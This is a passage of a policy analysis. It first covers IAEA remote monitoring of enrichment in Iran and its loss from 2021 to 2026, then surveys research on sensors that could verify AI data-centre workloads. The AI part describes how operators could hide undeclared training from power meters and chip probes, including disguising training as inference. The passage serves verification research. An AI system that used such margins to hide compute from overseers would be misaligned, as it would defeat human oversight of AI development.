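Remote data transmission replaced many inspection visits to the store at Sellafield. The IAEA and the European Commission inspected the store jointly, and because it held plutonium, they had been going every month, mainly to check and replace seals and to review camera recordings. *Use of Electronic Seals and Remote Data Transmission to Increase the Efficiency* (Persson, Ozols and colleagues, 2014) describes how Commission staff in Luxembourg instead checked the electronic seals once a week and forwarded the results to the IAEA. If the seal data showed something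 odd, they could look at the camera recordings, and they sent an inspector only if the recordings did not explain it.

The operator had to announce planned visits to the store by email well in advance. The number of inspections initially fell by half. The seals also worked in groups with fibre-optic COBRA seals, so the inspectors would lose little if one seal failed.

At Mochovce, the agency's trial equipment took a picture every five minutes and sent the images and seal data to Vienna by satellite once a day, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

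Rokkasho is the closest parallel to Natanz because both plants process nuclear material in bulk and could supply material for weapons. Hundreds of detectors at Rokkasho send readings over a dedicated network, but only as far as the IAEA's inspection centre at the plant. The IAEA therefore already sent readings to inspectors on site at one of the most heavily monitored plants in the world, in a state that was not under suspicion.

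The agency's examples of longer links involve less sensitive information than enrichment readings. The seals at Sellafield reported whether anyone had opened a store. Two types of system made up most of the 93 radiation monitors connected in 2010, and one of them counts fuel bundles as they leave a heavy-water reactor. Readings from an enrichment plant's header pipe can reveal much more about how well the plant works.

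### Iran's reasons and the inspectors'

Iran had resisted remote monitoring at Natanz before the plant enriched any uranium. In January 2007 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) again raised it as a required safeguards measure there. Iran declined "at this stage", as the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and Relevant Provisions of Security Council* (2007) records. Iran asked for a detailed legal basis and for examples of sensitive facilities in other states where the agency already used remote monitoring.

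The agency replied in February and accepted frequent visits by inspectors in place of remote monitoring, but only until FEP had more than 500 centrifuges. On 17 February inspectors learned that two cascades of 164 machines each were running under vacuum and that another two were nearly complete, which would bring the total to 656, above the limit. Remote monitoring was still unresolved when the agency reported five days later.

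Iran's request for examples was fair, and judging by Rokkasho, the answer was not obvious. The 2015 deal was later a compromise between the two sides. It allowed automatic collection, which the agency wanted, but the data were to go no further than a room on the site. It also gave the agency more people to work there, as Iran agreed to raise the number of inspectors it accepted to between 130 and 150 within nine months.

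Iran's other concern was espionage. Under the deal, the IAEA should take every precaution to protect Iran's commercial, technological and industrial secrets. A continuous record of pressure and enrichment shows when a plant starts, stops or runs badly. Anyone reading it live could also tell within minutes whether sabotage had worked.

Iranian officials voiced fears of this kind about cameras in 2021, after an attack on the Karaj workshop in June. SpaceWar reported suspicions in Iran that hackers had used the agency's cameras to prepare the attack, an idea Grossi called "absurd". The agency agreed to let Iranian security and judicial officials analyse a sample, with inspectors present, before new cameras were installed. Grossi told Iran International that other countries also routinely check cameras before installation. These reports contain no evidence that anyone had hacked the cameras.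 But a host country can't rule out hacking on reassurance alone, and it has less reason to worry about a device with no outside connection.

Encryption makes this problem harder because it prevents the host, as well as outsiders, from reading the data that leave its plant. One solution would be to sign the data at the sensor and encrypt them only at the edge of the site. Iran could then read everything that went out but not alter it.

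The IAEA is careful about sharing data because a host that sees exactly what inspectors see can learn what they miss. It shares some data with national authorities, case by case, and since 2009 has had an automated procedure for this. The operator or the state first sends in an encrypted declaration, and the agency's system releases its own data for that facility only after the declaration passes a set of checks. The operator therefore can't adjust its declaration to fit what the instruments recorded.

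With a data link to Vienna, inspectors make fewer and shorter visits, learn of faults earlier and are exposed to less radiation. Specialists can also review the data in an office at any time. The IAEA concedes that the savings are hard to measure, because remote monitoring is hard to separate from the rest of an inspection plan. The savings would have been smaller at Natanz than at Sellafield, since the deal already provided for inspectors to be in the country and to enter the plant daily on request.

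A link would have mattered more once cooperation broke down. Suppose inspectors copy the readings every seven days and the host shuts them out on the sixth. They lose six days of data, and the host controls the only copy. If the readings were sent every night, they would lose less than one day. The host could still cut the link, but the IAEA would know by the next morning and would keep everything it had already received.

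## The reliability record from 2016 to 2026

On 23 February 2021, inspectors lost access to the data from the enrichment monitor at Natanz, although the monitor was still running. Little public evidence exists on how well the instruments in Iran worked, but most of it is favourable. Inspectors' access to the readings was much less reliable, and the dates when it changed are well documented.

| Period | Enrichment monitors in Iran | Could inspectors use the data? |
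|---|---|---|
| 16 January 2016 to 23 February 2021 | OLEM at FEP | Yes, for 1,865 days |
| 23 February 2021 to 8 June 2022 | OLEM at FEP, with its data under seal in Iran | No, for 470 days |
| 10 June 2022 to late April 2023 | None reported | No data existed |
| Spring 2023 to 13 June 2025 | One EMD each at FFEP and PFEP | The IAEA evaluated data from the first months |
| Since 13 June 2025 | Condition unknown | No |

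The deal allowed inspectors to use the monitor for at least 15 years, or 5,479 days from 16 January 2016. They had access to its data for 34% of that time. For another 9%, it recorded data that they were not allowed to see.

### How well the instruments worked

Engineers usually express reliability as availability, the share of time an instrument is working. The IAEA's May 2023 report does not give this figure for the devices. Its account of them covers only when inspectors lost the data and when the agency removed the equipment, so the evidence on reliability is indirect.

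According to the IAEA, it verified and monitored Iran's commitments from January 2016 to February 2021 in the way the deal prescribed. This makes it unlikely that a monitor was out of order for months, but an outage of a few days is possible because inspectors also took samples. The monitors were working in July 2019, when they produced a result on the day inspectors needed it. The 2023 devices also passed an early check of their data.

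None of this shows how accurate the readings stayed over the years, although a calibration drift of 2% would not have hidden the July 2019 increase.

Inspectors lost much more data when their access ended than they would have lost to an unreliable instrument. If the OLEM had been out of order for a tenth of the time until February 2021, they would have missed 187 days of readings. Losing access meant they missed the remaining 3,614 days of the 15 years.

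The IAEA calls such equipment "unattended", but it still needs maintenance. Inspectors had to service the deal's monitoring equipment every three months, so Iran could let a device stop working by not letting them in. The IAEA reported a delay in servicing cameras it had installed at centrifuge workshops in Esfahan on 2 and 3 May 2023. The agency asked to service them in mid-August and received no reply. It reached them on 2 September, four months after installation, and reported that the servicing was successful.

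In June 2021, an incident that Iran called an attack damaged some of the IAEA's cameras at the Karaj workshop and destroyed data. The IAEA installed replacements in December but could not rule out that Iran had made centrifuge parts there in the meantime. The enrichment monitor was at another site, but its data faced the same kind of risk because after February 2021 they too were stored only in Iran.

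### Five years of usable data

Iran began to reduce its compliance with the deal on 8 May 2019, a year after the United States withdrew, and exceeded the enrichment limit that July. Inspectors continued to receive the monitor's data for another 19 months.

This makes sense if Iran was using the breaches to put pressure on the other parties, since a breach confirmed by the IAEA was more useful than one Iran merely claimed. Cutting off the data was a further step that Iran could hold in reserve. If so, the five years show only how the monitor performed in a plant whose operator had little reason to conceal what it was doing.

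Iran enriched uranium to 20% at Fordow during the last seven weeks of access, from 4 January 2021. The agency had no enrichment monitor there. The OLEM covered FEP, where Iran enriched uranium to no more than 5%.

The arrangement did not end for lack of money. In September 2022 the agency estimated that applying the Additional Protocol in Iran and monitoring the deal cost €9.8 million a year. Voluntary contributions made up €4.3 million of this, and states had already pledged enough to last until late August 2023.

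### Recording without access

On 21 February 2021, two days before Iran stopped carrying out its commitments under the deal, the agency and the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran reached a "temporary technical understanding". The equipment would keep running, inspectors would keep servicing it, and the data would stay in Iran under seal. If Iran returned to the deal, the agency would receive the data and could use it to reconstruct what had happened in the meantime.

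The understanding covered the online enrichment monitor (OLEM), the cameras that the agency did not need under the ordinary safeguards agreement, and a flow meter at the Khondab heavy-water plant. The agency also lost access to data from its electronic seals, according to the IAEA's May 2023 report.

Iran could offer the recordings in negotiations over sanctions, and the agency avoided an immediate gap in its record. But the recordings would be useful only if Iran eventually released them, and nobody could check them before then. A detector that failed the day after a service visit might have recorded nothing for three months. The agency accepted that it would first have to confirm the integrity, comprehensiveness and accuracy of the data. The monitor was supposed to be recording throughout the 470 days, but it is not established that the record is complete.

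Accounts of the servicing differ. Crisis Group quotes Grossi telling the IAEA's Board of Governors, apparently in 2021, that Iran had not responded to requests for access to the monitoring equipment. He warned that this was "seriously compromising" the agency's ability to maintain continuity of knowledge. In June 2022, however, the agency wrote that Iran had continued to permit servicing at the necessary three-month intervals. Both accounts could be true if Iran answered late but eventually let inspectors in, though the later one does not mention the dispute.

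Inspectors still had regular access to all three enrichment plants, but could no longer demand to enter on any given day. They could still measure the enriched uranium once Iran had removed it from the process. By late August 2022, the agency had verified 4,094.8 kg of UF6 enriched to up to 5% that FEP had produced since mid-February 2021. By May 2023, the total had reached 8,046.3 kg.

Such checks could correct Iran's figures. For the three months to 12 May 2023, Iran estimated that PFEP had produced 16.6 kg of UF6 enriched to up to 60%. The agency measured 17.8 kg, about 7% more. Until inspectors could measure the product, the agency had to rely on Iran's estimate, so it could no longer calculate the total stock precisely for any given day.

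Losing the monitor's data did less damage than losing the camera recordings. Uranium in a cylinder keeps its enrichment level, so a laboratory can measure it months later. Inspectors mainly lost speed and the record of any brief changes in enrichment. Workshop cameras, however, record work that may leave no trace on site, because Iran can move finished rotor tubes elsewhere.

### The removal of June 2022

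On 8 June 2022, Iran told the IAEA in a letter that the cameras, the OLEM and the flow meter "will be removed". It described them as equipment used beyond its commitments under the safeguards agreement. That day, the IAEA's Board of Governors passed a resolution expressing profound concern about uranium traces at three undeclared locations. The timing suggests that Iran was responding to the resolution, but Iran gave only the legal reason in its letter.

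The agency's inspectors removed the equipment between 9 and 11 June. They took down 27 cameras, starting with those at a research centre in Tehran and two workshops in Esfahan. The OLEM and the electronic seals used under the deal stopped operating on 10 June. Inspectors stored the equipment at each location under agency seals.

The IAEA continued to use seals under the ordinary safeguards agreement. In March 2023, for example, Iran shipped a new fuel assembly to a research reactor in Tehran under an IAEA seal. That May, a fuel plant at Esfahan held 69.55 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, all under the agency's seals or cameras. This was about three fifths of the amount Iran then had at that level in the form of UF6.

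When the equipment was removed, Grossi set a deadline of three to four weeks for reinstalling it. If the agency met that deadline and the stored data stayed under seal, it might still be able to check Iran's declarations against the recordings. The agency didn't explain why it chose that period. The likely reason is that a workshop can make only a limited number of centrifuge parts in a month, so the most that inspectors could have missed, though growing every week, was still fairly small.

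The window closed in early July 2022, and the agency's assessments became steadily bleaker:

| Date | What the IAEA thought it could recover |
|---|---|
| June 2022 | A check on Iran's declarations, if the interruption was short |
| September 2022 | "Considerable challenges", even with full records and intact data |
| May 2023 | No continuity of knowledge; only a new baseline with significant uncertainty |
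| May 2025 | Continuity of knowledge that "will not be possible to restore" |

To establish a new baseline, inspectors would count everything they could find and restart the record from that count. They could then detect later changes, but the count would not include anything Iran had made and moved beforehand.

All these warnings concern centrifuges and their parts, heavy water, and uranium ore concentrate, from which Iran makes UF6. None concerns the enrichment level. In May 2023, the agency published a list of what it could no longer do because Iran had stopped implementing the deal. The list includes verifying the material inside the enrichment process and the machines in storage, but it does not include measuring enrichment.

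The agency has not reported putting a monitor back at FEP, although the plant grew. In May 2023 Iran was feeding 50 cascades there, compared with the 30 the deal allowed.

### The two devices of 2023

No enrichment monitor was reported at any Iranian plant for more than ten months. The particles enriched to 83.7% at Fordow in January 2023 date from this period. On 4 March, Grossi and Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, agreed a joint statement under which Iran would allow further monitoring "on a voluntary basis". Officials worked out some of the details in Tehran ten days later.

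In late April and early May 2023, the agency installed one enrichment monitoring device (EMD) at Fordow and one at the pilot plant at Natanz. The devices were meant to monitor highly enriched uranium, which Iran produced at these two plants and not at FEP.

Grossi said that the agency had installed a monitor at Fordow for the first time, although some press reports said that it had "re-installed" one. The record supports Grossi, because the equipment removed in June 2022 included only one enrichment monitor, the OLEM at FEP, and the deal had banned uranium from Fordow.

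In September 2023 the agency reported that the data collected so far confirmed the "general good functioning of the systems". This is the most direct published assessment of an enrichment monitor's performance in Iran, but it covers only about four months and includes no figures for accuracy or outages. The agency had also identified technical adjustments and changes to operational procedures needed before it could commission the devices (accept them for routine use). It was discussing these changes with Iran.

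The agency could evaluate data from the EMDs, but Iran withheld all recordings from the cameras installed at Esfahan that same spring. This may be because EMDs measure uranium that Iran has to declare and that inspectors can sample anyway, while the cameras recorded the manufacture of centrifuge parts, which inspectors had no other way to monitor.

The agency reported no further progress under the joint statement between June and September, so the devices were still not in routine use by the autumn. On 16 September Iran barred several of the agency's experienced inspectors, which the agency said seriously affected its work, "in particular at the enrichment facilities". Later that month Grossi told Eslami that Iran appeared to have "frozen" the joint statement. According to the IAEA, Eslami replied that he expected no significant progress while sanctions remained.

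The agency then proposed a compromise on the cameras. When inspectors serviced them every three months, they would run a limited number of consistency checks on the stored recordings, without receiving all the data. Iran called this "not acceptable" and offered no alternative.

It is uncertain whether the agency finished commissioning the EMDs before June 2025, but the need for them had grown. *Iran Accepts Tougher Oversight at Fordow Enrichment Plant, IAEA Reports* (Murphy, 2024) describes Iran increasing production at Fordow to at least 35 kg of uranium enriched to 60% a month, up from 5–7 kg. Iran agreed to more frequent and more intensive safeguards there. If the monitor was working, it could show that the gas stayed at 60%, but not how much Iran was producing.

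Inspectors were still the main safeguard. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* reports hundreds of inspections and the equivalent of more than 1,000 person-days of work a year. The IAEA (2025) last verified enrichment capacity at Fordow on 28 May, 16 days before the attacks began.

### The dispute over the voluntary measures

Iran argued that it could end access to the OLEM because it had accepted the monitor voluntarily, as part of a deal that the United States abandoned in 2018. It put up with the resulting sanctions for a year before reducing its own compliance, and its parliament then passed a law ending the transparency measures. In June 2023 Iran cited that law again when it refused to hand over the camera recordings.

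This argument is strong for the monitor. In June 2022 the agency itself referred to Iran's decision to stop "the voluntary measures as envisaged in the JCPOA". The safeguards agreement did not require Iran to host the instrument, whatever the European parties thought of Iran's right to reduce its compliance with the JCPOA.

In February 2021, Iran also suspended modified Code 3.1, which the argument does not cover. This rule requires a state to give the agency design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. The agency considers the rule part of Iran's safeguards arrangements, which Iran can't change alone, even by passing a law. By November 2023, among states with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement, only Iran was not applying the rule.

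The agency objected to removing the equipment mainly because inspectors would know less about Iran's program. Grossi warned in June 2022 that even if Iran later returned to the deal in full, inspectors could never be fully confident that it had declared all the centrifuges, heavy water and ore concentrate it had made since February 2021. Any future agreement would therefore start from a less certain record of what Iran had produced.

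The two arguments mostly address different questions. Iran could be within its rights to remove the equipment even if the loss is permanent. The agency's argument is strongest for the cameras and weaker for the OLEM, because inspectors could still sample the product without it.

### After the attacks of June 2025

Israel began its attacks on 13 June 2025. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the fighting ended two days later. The IAEA stopped all verification work in the field when the attacks began, and it lists FEP, PFEP and FFEP among the facilities affected (IAEA 2025). At the end of June it withdrew its remaining inspectors from Iran for safety reasons.

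The fate of the two EMDs is uncertain because inspectors have not returned to the plants to examine them or collect their data. Even if the devices survived, they probably have nothing to measure. The Institute for Science and International Security (2025) concluded that the attacks had destroyed or disabled all of the almost 22,000 centrifuges installed at the three plants.

The OLEM was also at risk because inspectors had left it in sealed storage at Natanz, probably with its unread recordings. If the attacks destroyed the recordings, the agency could not recover the 470 days of data under any later agreement.

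Several attempts to restore access then failed. On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspections and reporting at all declared facilities, but Iran declared it void on 20 November. Inspectors did visit some undamaged plants. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the agency stopped its work in Iran again.

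A memorandum that the US and Iranian presidents signed in June 2026 might have created a new use for enrichment monitors, but Donald Trump declared it over on 8 July. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*, a Persian text of the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, describes the two sides' agreement to decide in a final deal what would happen to Iran's enriched uranium, including by diluting it on site under the agency's supervision. Inspectors had used enrichment monitors for similar dilution work at Portsmouth in the 1990s.

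On 9 September 2026, the Board of Governors voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the council is unlikely to act because China and Russia opposed the decision and can veto any resolution.

By November 2026, the only nuclear facility that inspectors had recently visited was the power reactor at Bushehr. The agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran still had, or where it was. Satellite images had shown regular vehicle traffic around the entrances to a tunnel complex at Esfahan, where Iran had stored UF6 enriched to up to 20% and 60%. Any seals left on that material are no help until inspectors can reach them. The agency wrote in its November report that it could not conclude that Iran had diverted no declared material, according to an AFP story in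 Arab News. It lacked the evidence to rule out diversion, but did not claim that Iran had diverted any material.

Grossi said on 18 November that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's stocks of enriched uranium at the affected facilities about 18 months earlier, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. If inspectors were allowed in, they could measure whatever uranium is left, but they would have to account for any shortfall without a record of what happened after the attacks.

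The agency also cannot confirm that enrichment has stopped. In February 2026 it asked to check the design of another declared enrichment plant, at Esfahan, and Iran refused. But Grossi said in October that there was no sign that Iran was trying to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities.

Iran now gives different reasons from those of 2021. It can't argue that the measures are voluntary, because the dispute is over ordinary inspection under a binding treaty. In February 2026 it wrote to the agency that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (English wording from JNS's *IAEA unable to verify Iran halted enrichment after war*). Its ambassador told the Board in September that safe access to the bombed sites was materially impossible. The agency answers that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. France, Germany, the United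 Kingdom and the United States add that, according to Grossi, no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning.

Iranian officials also fear that inspections help their enemies choose targets. ABNA24's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, an account from the Iranian side, argues that the United States has access to inspectors' information and could use it to plan attacks. Iran International reported that Grossi dismissed the claim that the agency's data enabled the 2025 attacks as an "absurd narrative". These exchanges have produced no evidence that anyone leaked inspection data. But even the agency's published reports describe Iran's plants in detail, including the number and type of cascades running in each. A state that expects another attack has an obvious reason to stop supplying such information.

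Grossi proposed a gradual return when he briefed the UN Security Council on 27 October 2026, and suggested revisiting the Cairo agreement to deal with the practical problems at damaged sites. Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's deputy foreign minister, said in November that inspectors would not enter those sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met. During the Cairo talks in 2025, Grossi had said that they covered only standard measures under the safeguards agreement. Iran had permitted the OLEM and the EMDs voluntarily, so the agency would have to negotiate separately to install a continuous monitor again.

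## What always-on sensors could measure in an AI data centre

An AI data centre is a building filled with chips that do the arithmetic behind AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out very large numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. A server often holds eight GPUs joined by fast links. Operators stack the servers in racks, connect the racks through network switches, and install power and cooling equipment.

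A chip's workload is the computation it is running. Training creates a model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. Inference applies the finished weights to users' requests. The same chips can do both, and can also run weather forecasts or render films.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) divides a training step into three parts. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of examples. The backward pass computes how each weight contributed to the errors, and the optimizer update then changes the weights. Inference needs only forward passes.

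Large training runs spread this work over thousands of chips. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes different examples, and the groups combine their corrections at the end of each step. In pipeline parallelism, chips hold successive layers of the model, and each passes its results to the next. Every chip has to wait for the slowest, so the whole cluster computes and pauses together. Inference lacks this shared rhythm because users send requests at irregular times.

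Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 chips for 54 days, according to *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025). *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) explains that such a run resembles a large, fairly steady industrial load from hour to hour, although a site's power can drop within seconds from nearly full use towards 20–25%. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training peaked within about 3% of the equipment's maximum power rating, while inference left about 21% unused.

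### The nearest counterpart to the enrichment level

The monitor at Natanz measured one physical property of the gas, its enrichment level, which the deal limited. No single property of a running chip corresponds to it. A multiplication uses electricity whether it is part of a forbidden training run or a weather forecast. Inspectors would have to find out what kind of work the chips are doing, which is the closer match to enrichment level, and, separately, how much of it they are doing, which is more like Iran's stock of enriched uranium.

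Rules on AI have so far relied on the amount of computation. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) notes that a US executive order required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single addition or multiplication of the kind chips use for training. The order was in force from October 2023 to January 2025. Its threshold applied only to training runs, so an inspector checking compliance would have needed to know both the amount of computation and its purpose.

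| Question at Natanz | Counterpart in a data centre | What sensors could measure |
|---|---|---|
| How enriched? | What kind of workload? | Patterns in power, network traffic or chip counters |
| How much? | How many operations? | Energy used, with the number of chips and the running time |
| Where? | At which site are the chips? | How long a chip's signed reply takes to arrive |
| With which machines? | How many chips, and how connected? | Whether anyone has opened a rack or moved a cable |

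*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes Shavit's 2023 proposal for "training transcripts", snapshots of a model's weights that a developer would save during training. Later proposals combine several kinds of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) outlines six largely independent layers of verification, based on existing literature and 18 expert interviews. Three use technology: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, and analogue sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff.

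Their proposals cover only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of chips used over several months. They expect operators will probably be able to get around the technical layers until research and infrastructure advance substantially.

### How long 10²⁶ operations take

Suppose that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a training run uses 40% of this capacity. A site with 10,000 chips would then perform:

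10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take 25 million seconds, or about 289 days. With 100,000 chips, they take about 29 days. On the same assumptions, the Llama 3 run comes to about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, just under a third of the former US threshold.

The number of chips and their running time set an upper limit on how many operations they can perform. At full speed, 10,000 such chips can perform 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. Inspectors could establish this limit by counting chips, without any sensor. A power meter could lower it by showing that the chips were idle for part of the time.

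Estimating the number of operations from electricity use is harder. If each chip in the example draws 700 watts, the 10,000 chips use 7 megawatts, and 10²⁶ operations take about 49 gigawatt-hours, or 1.75 trillionths of a joule per operation. But the energy per operation changes with the precision of the numbers, their values, the chip's voltage and how far the data travel. If each operation took half as much energy, the same electricity would be enough for 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

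Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much this matters to an inspector. They describe the energy E that a site uses as:

E = r₁C₁ + r₂C₂ + E₀

C₁ is the number of declared operations, C₂ is the number of undeclared ones, r₁ and r₂ are the average energy used per operation of each kind, and E₀ is the energy used by everything else, such as cooling and idle circuits. The meter measures only the total energy, E. An inspector who knows the other quantities only within a range has to accept any total that declared work alone could explain.

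Suppose an operator declares 50 units of work, each of which could take between 1.0 and 1.4 joules. A reading of 70 joules would be consistent with the declaration. But if the declared work took only 50 joules, the other 20 could have powered undeclared work. At 0.8 joules a unit, that would be 25 undeclared units, half the declared amount. If the inspector could narrow the energy use of the declared work to between 1.0 and 1.04 joules a unit, only 2 joules would be in doubt, enough for 2.5 undeclared units.

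Running the declared work again and measuring it gives a narrower estimate of the energy it uses. Kimpson and colleagues calculated the effect from measurements on NVIDIA's A100, an older chip, and assumed a perfect meter. They express the most work that could be hidden as a share of what the machine could do in the same period. The last column below applies their percentages to the 10,000 chips in the example, which could perform 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 289 days at full speed.

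| What the inspector has | Hidden work that the meter cannot rule out | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Power readings only, cautious upper limit | 116% of capacity | 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations |
| Power readings only, for a specific schedule with matching energy use | At least 41% | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Power readings, re-running of declared work and the tightest other restrictions | 5.9% | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |

The first figure exceeds 100% because capacity is calculated for the number format the operator declared, and the chip can work faster in another format. For example, an A100 can perform twice as many operations per second on 8-bit integers as on 16-bit floating-point numbers.

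A power meter alone could miss an undeclared run as large as the former threshold. With the strongest additional checks, the largest run that could be missed falls to about 15% of that threshold. Even an exact energy total would not show what the chips had computed, since 49 gigawatt-hours could have powered training, inference or weather forecasts.

Power meters are ordinary products, and a site's total power consumption reveals little beyond how busy the site is. Researchers are still working out how to convert that consumption into an upper limit on how much computation the site performs.

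### The pulse of a training run

Moment-to-moment changes in power draw are better evidence of what kind of work a data centre is doing than its total power draw is. During training, chips draw more power while they compute and less while they exchange corrections. This cycle repeats roughly once a second, so a meter on the site's main supply should register a regular pulse.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software designed to find the pulse even when its frequency drifts, which happens when a chip overheats or a network link slows down. The software splits the meter's record into overlapping 16-second frames and measures the strength of each frequency in each frame. It then looks for a strong signal whose frequency changes only gradually between frames.

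They tested the software on simulated five-minute records in which one workload accounted for 90% of the chips' peak power and eight small training jobs ran in the background. When the main workload was training, the software detected it at least 96% of the time. When the main workload was inference, the software raised a false alarm in 1% of records. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady pulse, but only 23% when the frequency typically drifted by 0.4 cycles a second.

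A day contains 288 five-minute records, so a 1% error rate would produce about three false alarms a day at a site that mainly ran inference. Inspectors would probably combine many records before acting.

The method needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Readings averaged over a full second would not show a pulse that repeats every second, because each would cover one complete cycle. Meters this fast are well within current technology.

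Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real site with many chips, and their basic model assumes that changes in power reach the meter undistorted. Because the software detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, other equipment with a similar cycle could set it off.

### Probes on individual chips

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200 chip. The probe measured from outside the cables, much as the OLEM measures through a pipe wall, and took 10 million readings a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 open models in training and inference, and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip.

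The software first classifies a trace as AI work or not, then classifies AI work as training or inference. It was right 97% of the time on models that were new to it. The optimizer update was especially recognisable because it depends more on the speed of the chip's memory than on arithmetic, which makes the current briefly quieter.

Gargiulo and Kulp also disguised training as inference in four ways. Their strengthened software detected at least 99% of the traces for three of the disguises but only 48–88% for the fourth, depending on the model. An extra rule aimed at the optimizer update raised the lowest figure to 98%.

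An always-on sensor that labels each chip every five seconds produces 17,280 labels per chip a day, so even at 97% accuracy, about 500 of them would be wrong. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, therefore raised an alarm only when at least three of five consecutive readings looked wrong.

Kimpson's software learns what the declared work looks like and flags everything else, so it needs no examples of forbidden training. He used the same type of chip and a small model with 168 million weights, and recorded 23.4 hours of current readings. The software detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

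The false-alarm rate of one in 8.8 hours is weak evidence about inference, because the chip was idle for about 8.35 of those hours. It answered requests for less than half an hour without a false alarm, but that period was so short that the true rate during inference could be as high as about six an hour. Even at the overall rate, a site with 10,000 monitored chips would have some 1,100 false alarms an hour.

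An alarm from this system means that the chip did something undeclared, but not necessarily that it trained a model. In Kimpson's tests, undeclared non-AI work kept the alarm on 99.8% of the time. He compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which inspectors investigate before deciding whether anyone has broken a rule.

The method also requires a complete and honest recording of all permitted work. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the recording, the monitor's alarm was on almost whenever the chip was idle. Recording about four minutes of work on one day was also not enough. In a separate check, software using such recordings flagged an average of 29% of the same type of declared work on other days, or 22% when the runs on both days followed the same protocol. A commercial site that serves many models would have to record far more kinds of work than the three in this experiment.

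Fast probes close to a chip can expose more than the type of workload. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered the structure and weights of models from physical signals, and other research that reconstructed users' text from the way some models route work internally. A slower probe would reduce this risk. Gargiulo and Kulp's own classifier worked almost as well using one reading in 256, or about 39,000 a second, as it did using them all, so inspectors may not need the most revealing data.

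Probes like these are already on sale, but using them for inspection is experimental. The laboratory results come from one type of chip, and the experiments have not shown that a probe can monitor several chips at once.

### Network traffic between chips

A network switch can record which machines exchange data, when, for how long and how much, without recording the contents. LLMPrism, the system that Jiang and colleagues built, uses such records to reconstruct training jobs:

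1. It groups chips that send each other data, since chips in different jobs normally do not.
2. It merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers.
3. It sorts the traffic by size. Pipeline messages within a step are all the same size, while data-parallel exchanges vary.
4. It uses the data-parallel exchange at the end of each step to work out when the step finished.

In a test on 2,880 GPUs, researchers identified 19 training jobs from one minute of records and confirmed this with the people running the jobs. In five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each, the system identified every type of exchange correctly. It estimated the timing of training steps to within 0.3%.

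LLMPrism is the most mature of these systems for classifying AI work. Engineers have used it to find faults on a large commercial platform since October 2024. But the platform exists to train language models, so the software could be designed on the assumption that the work was training. In tests it could tell one training job from another, but the tests did not show whether it can tell training from inference. Its users also had no reason to hide anything from it.

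Some traffic never reaches a network switch. In tensor parallelism, several chips share a calculation and exchange so much data that operators usually keep them in one server. *MonkeyTree* (2026) calculated the traffic for two large models on 128 GPUs. Tensor-parallel traffic was the largest category but stayed inside the servers. Between servers, data-parallel traffic was 7.5 times as large as pipeline traffic for one model and 29.4 times as large for the other. A sensor at the switches would therefore miss the tensor-parallel traffic but record the data-parallel exchange that marks the end of each training step.

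Even without their contents, these records show how many machines a customer uses and how it divides a model among them. Customers keep these commercial secrets from the platform's owner.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) instead propose a device on the data centre's outer connections that would calculate hashes, or short digital fingerprints, of all data entering or leaving the site. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. Inspectors could later pick a hash at random and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check the data against the declared work without showing it to the inspectors.

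A passive splitter in the optical fibre would give the operator a copy of everything the inspectors received, so the operator could check that the device sent nothing except hashes. The design needs no processor that both sides would have to trust. The device would cover only data that cross the site's boundary, so it would give no direct evidence of a computation whose results stayed inside. Nobody has built it yet, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration model would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

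### Counters and signed reports from the chips

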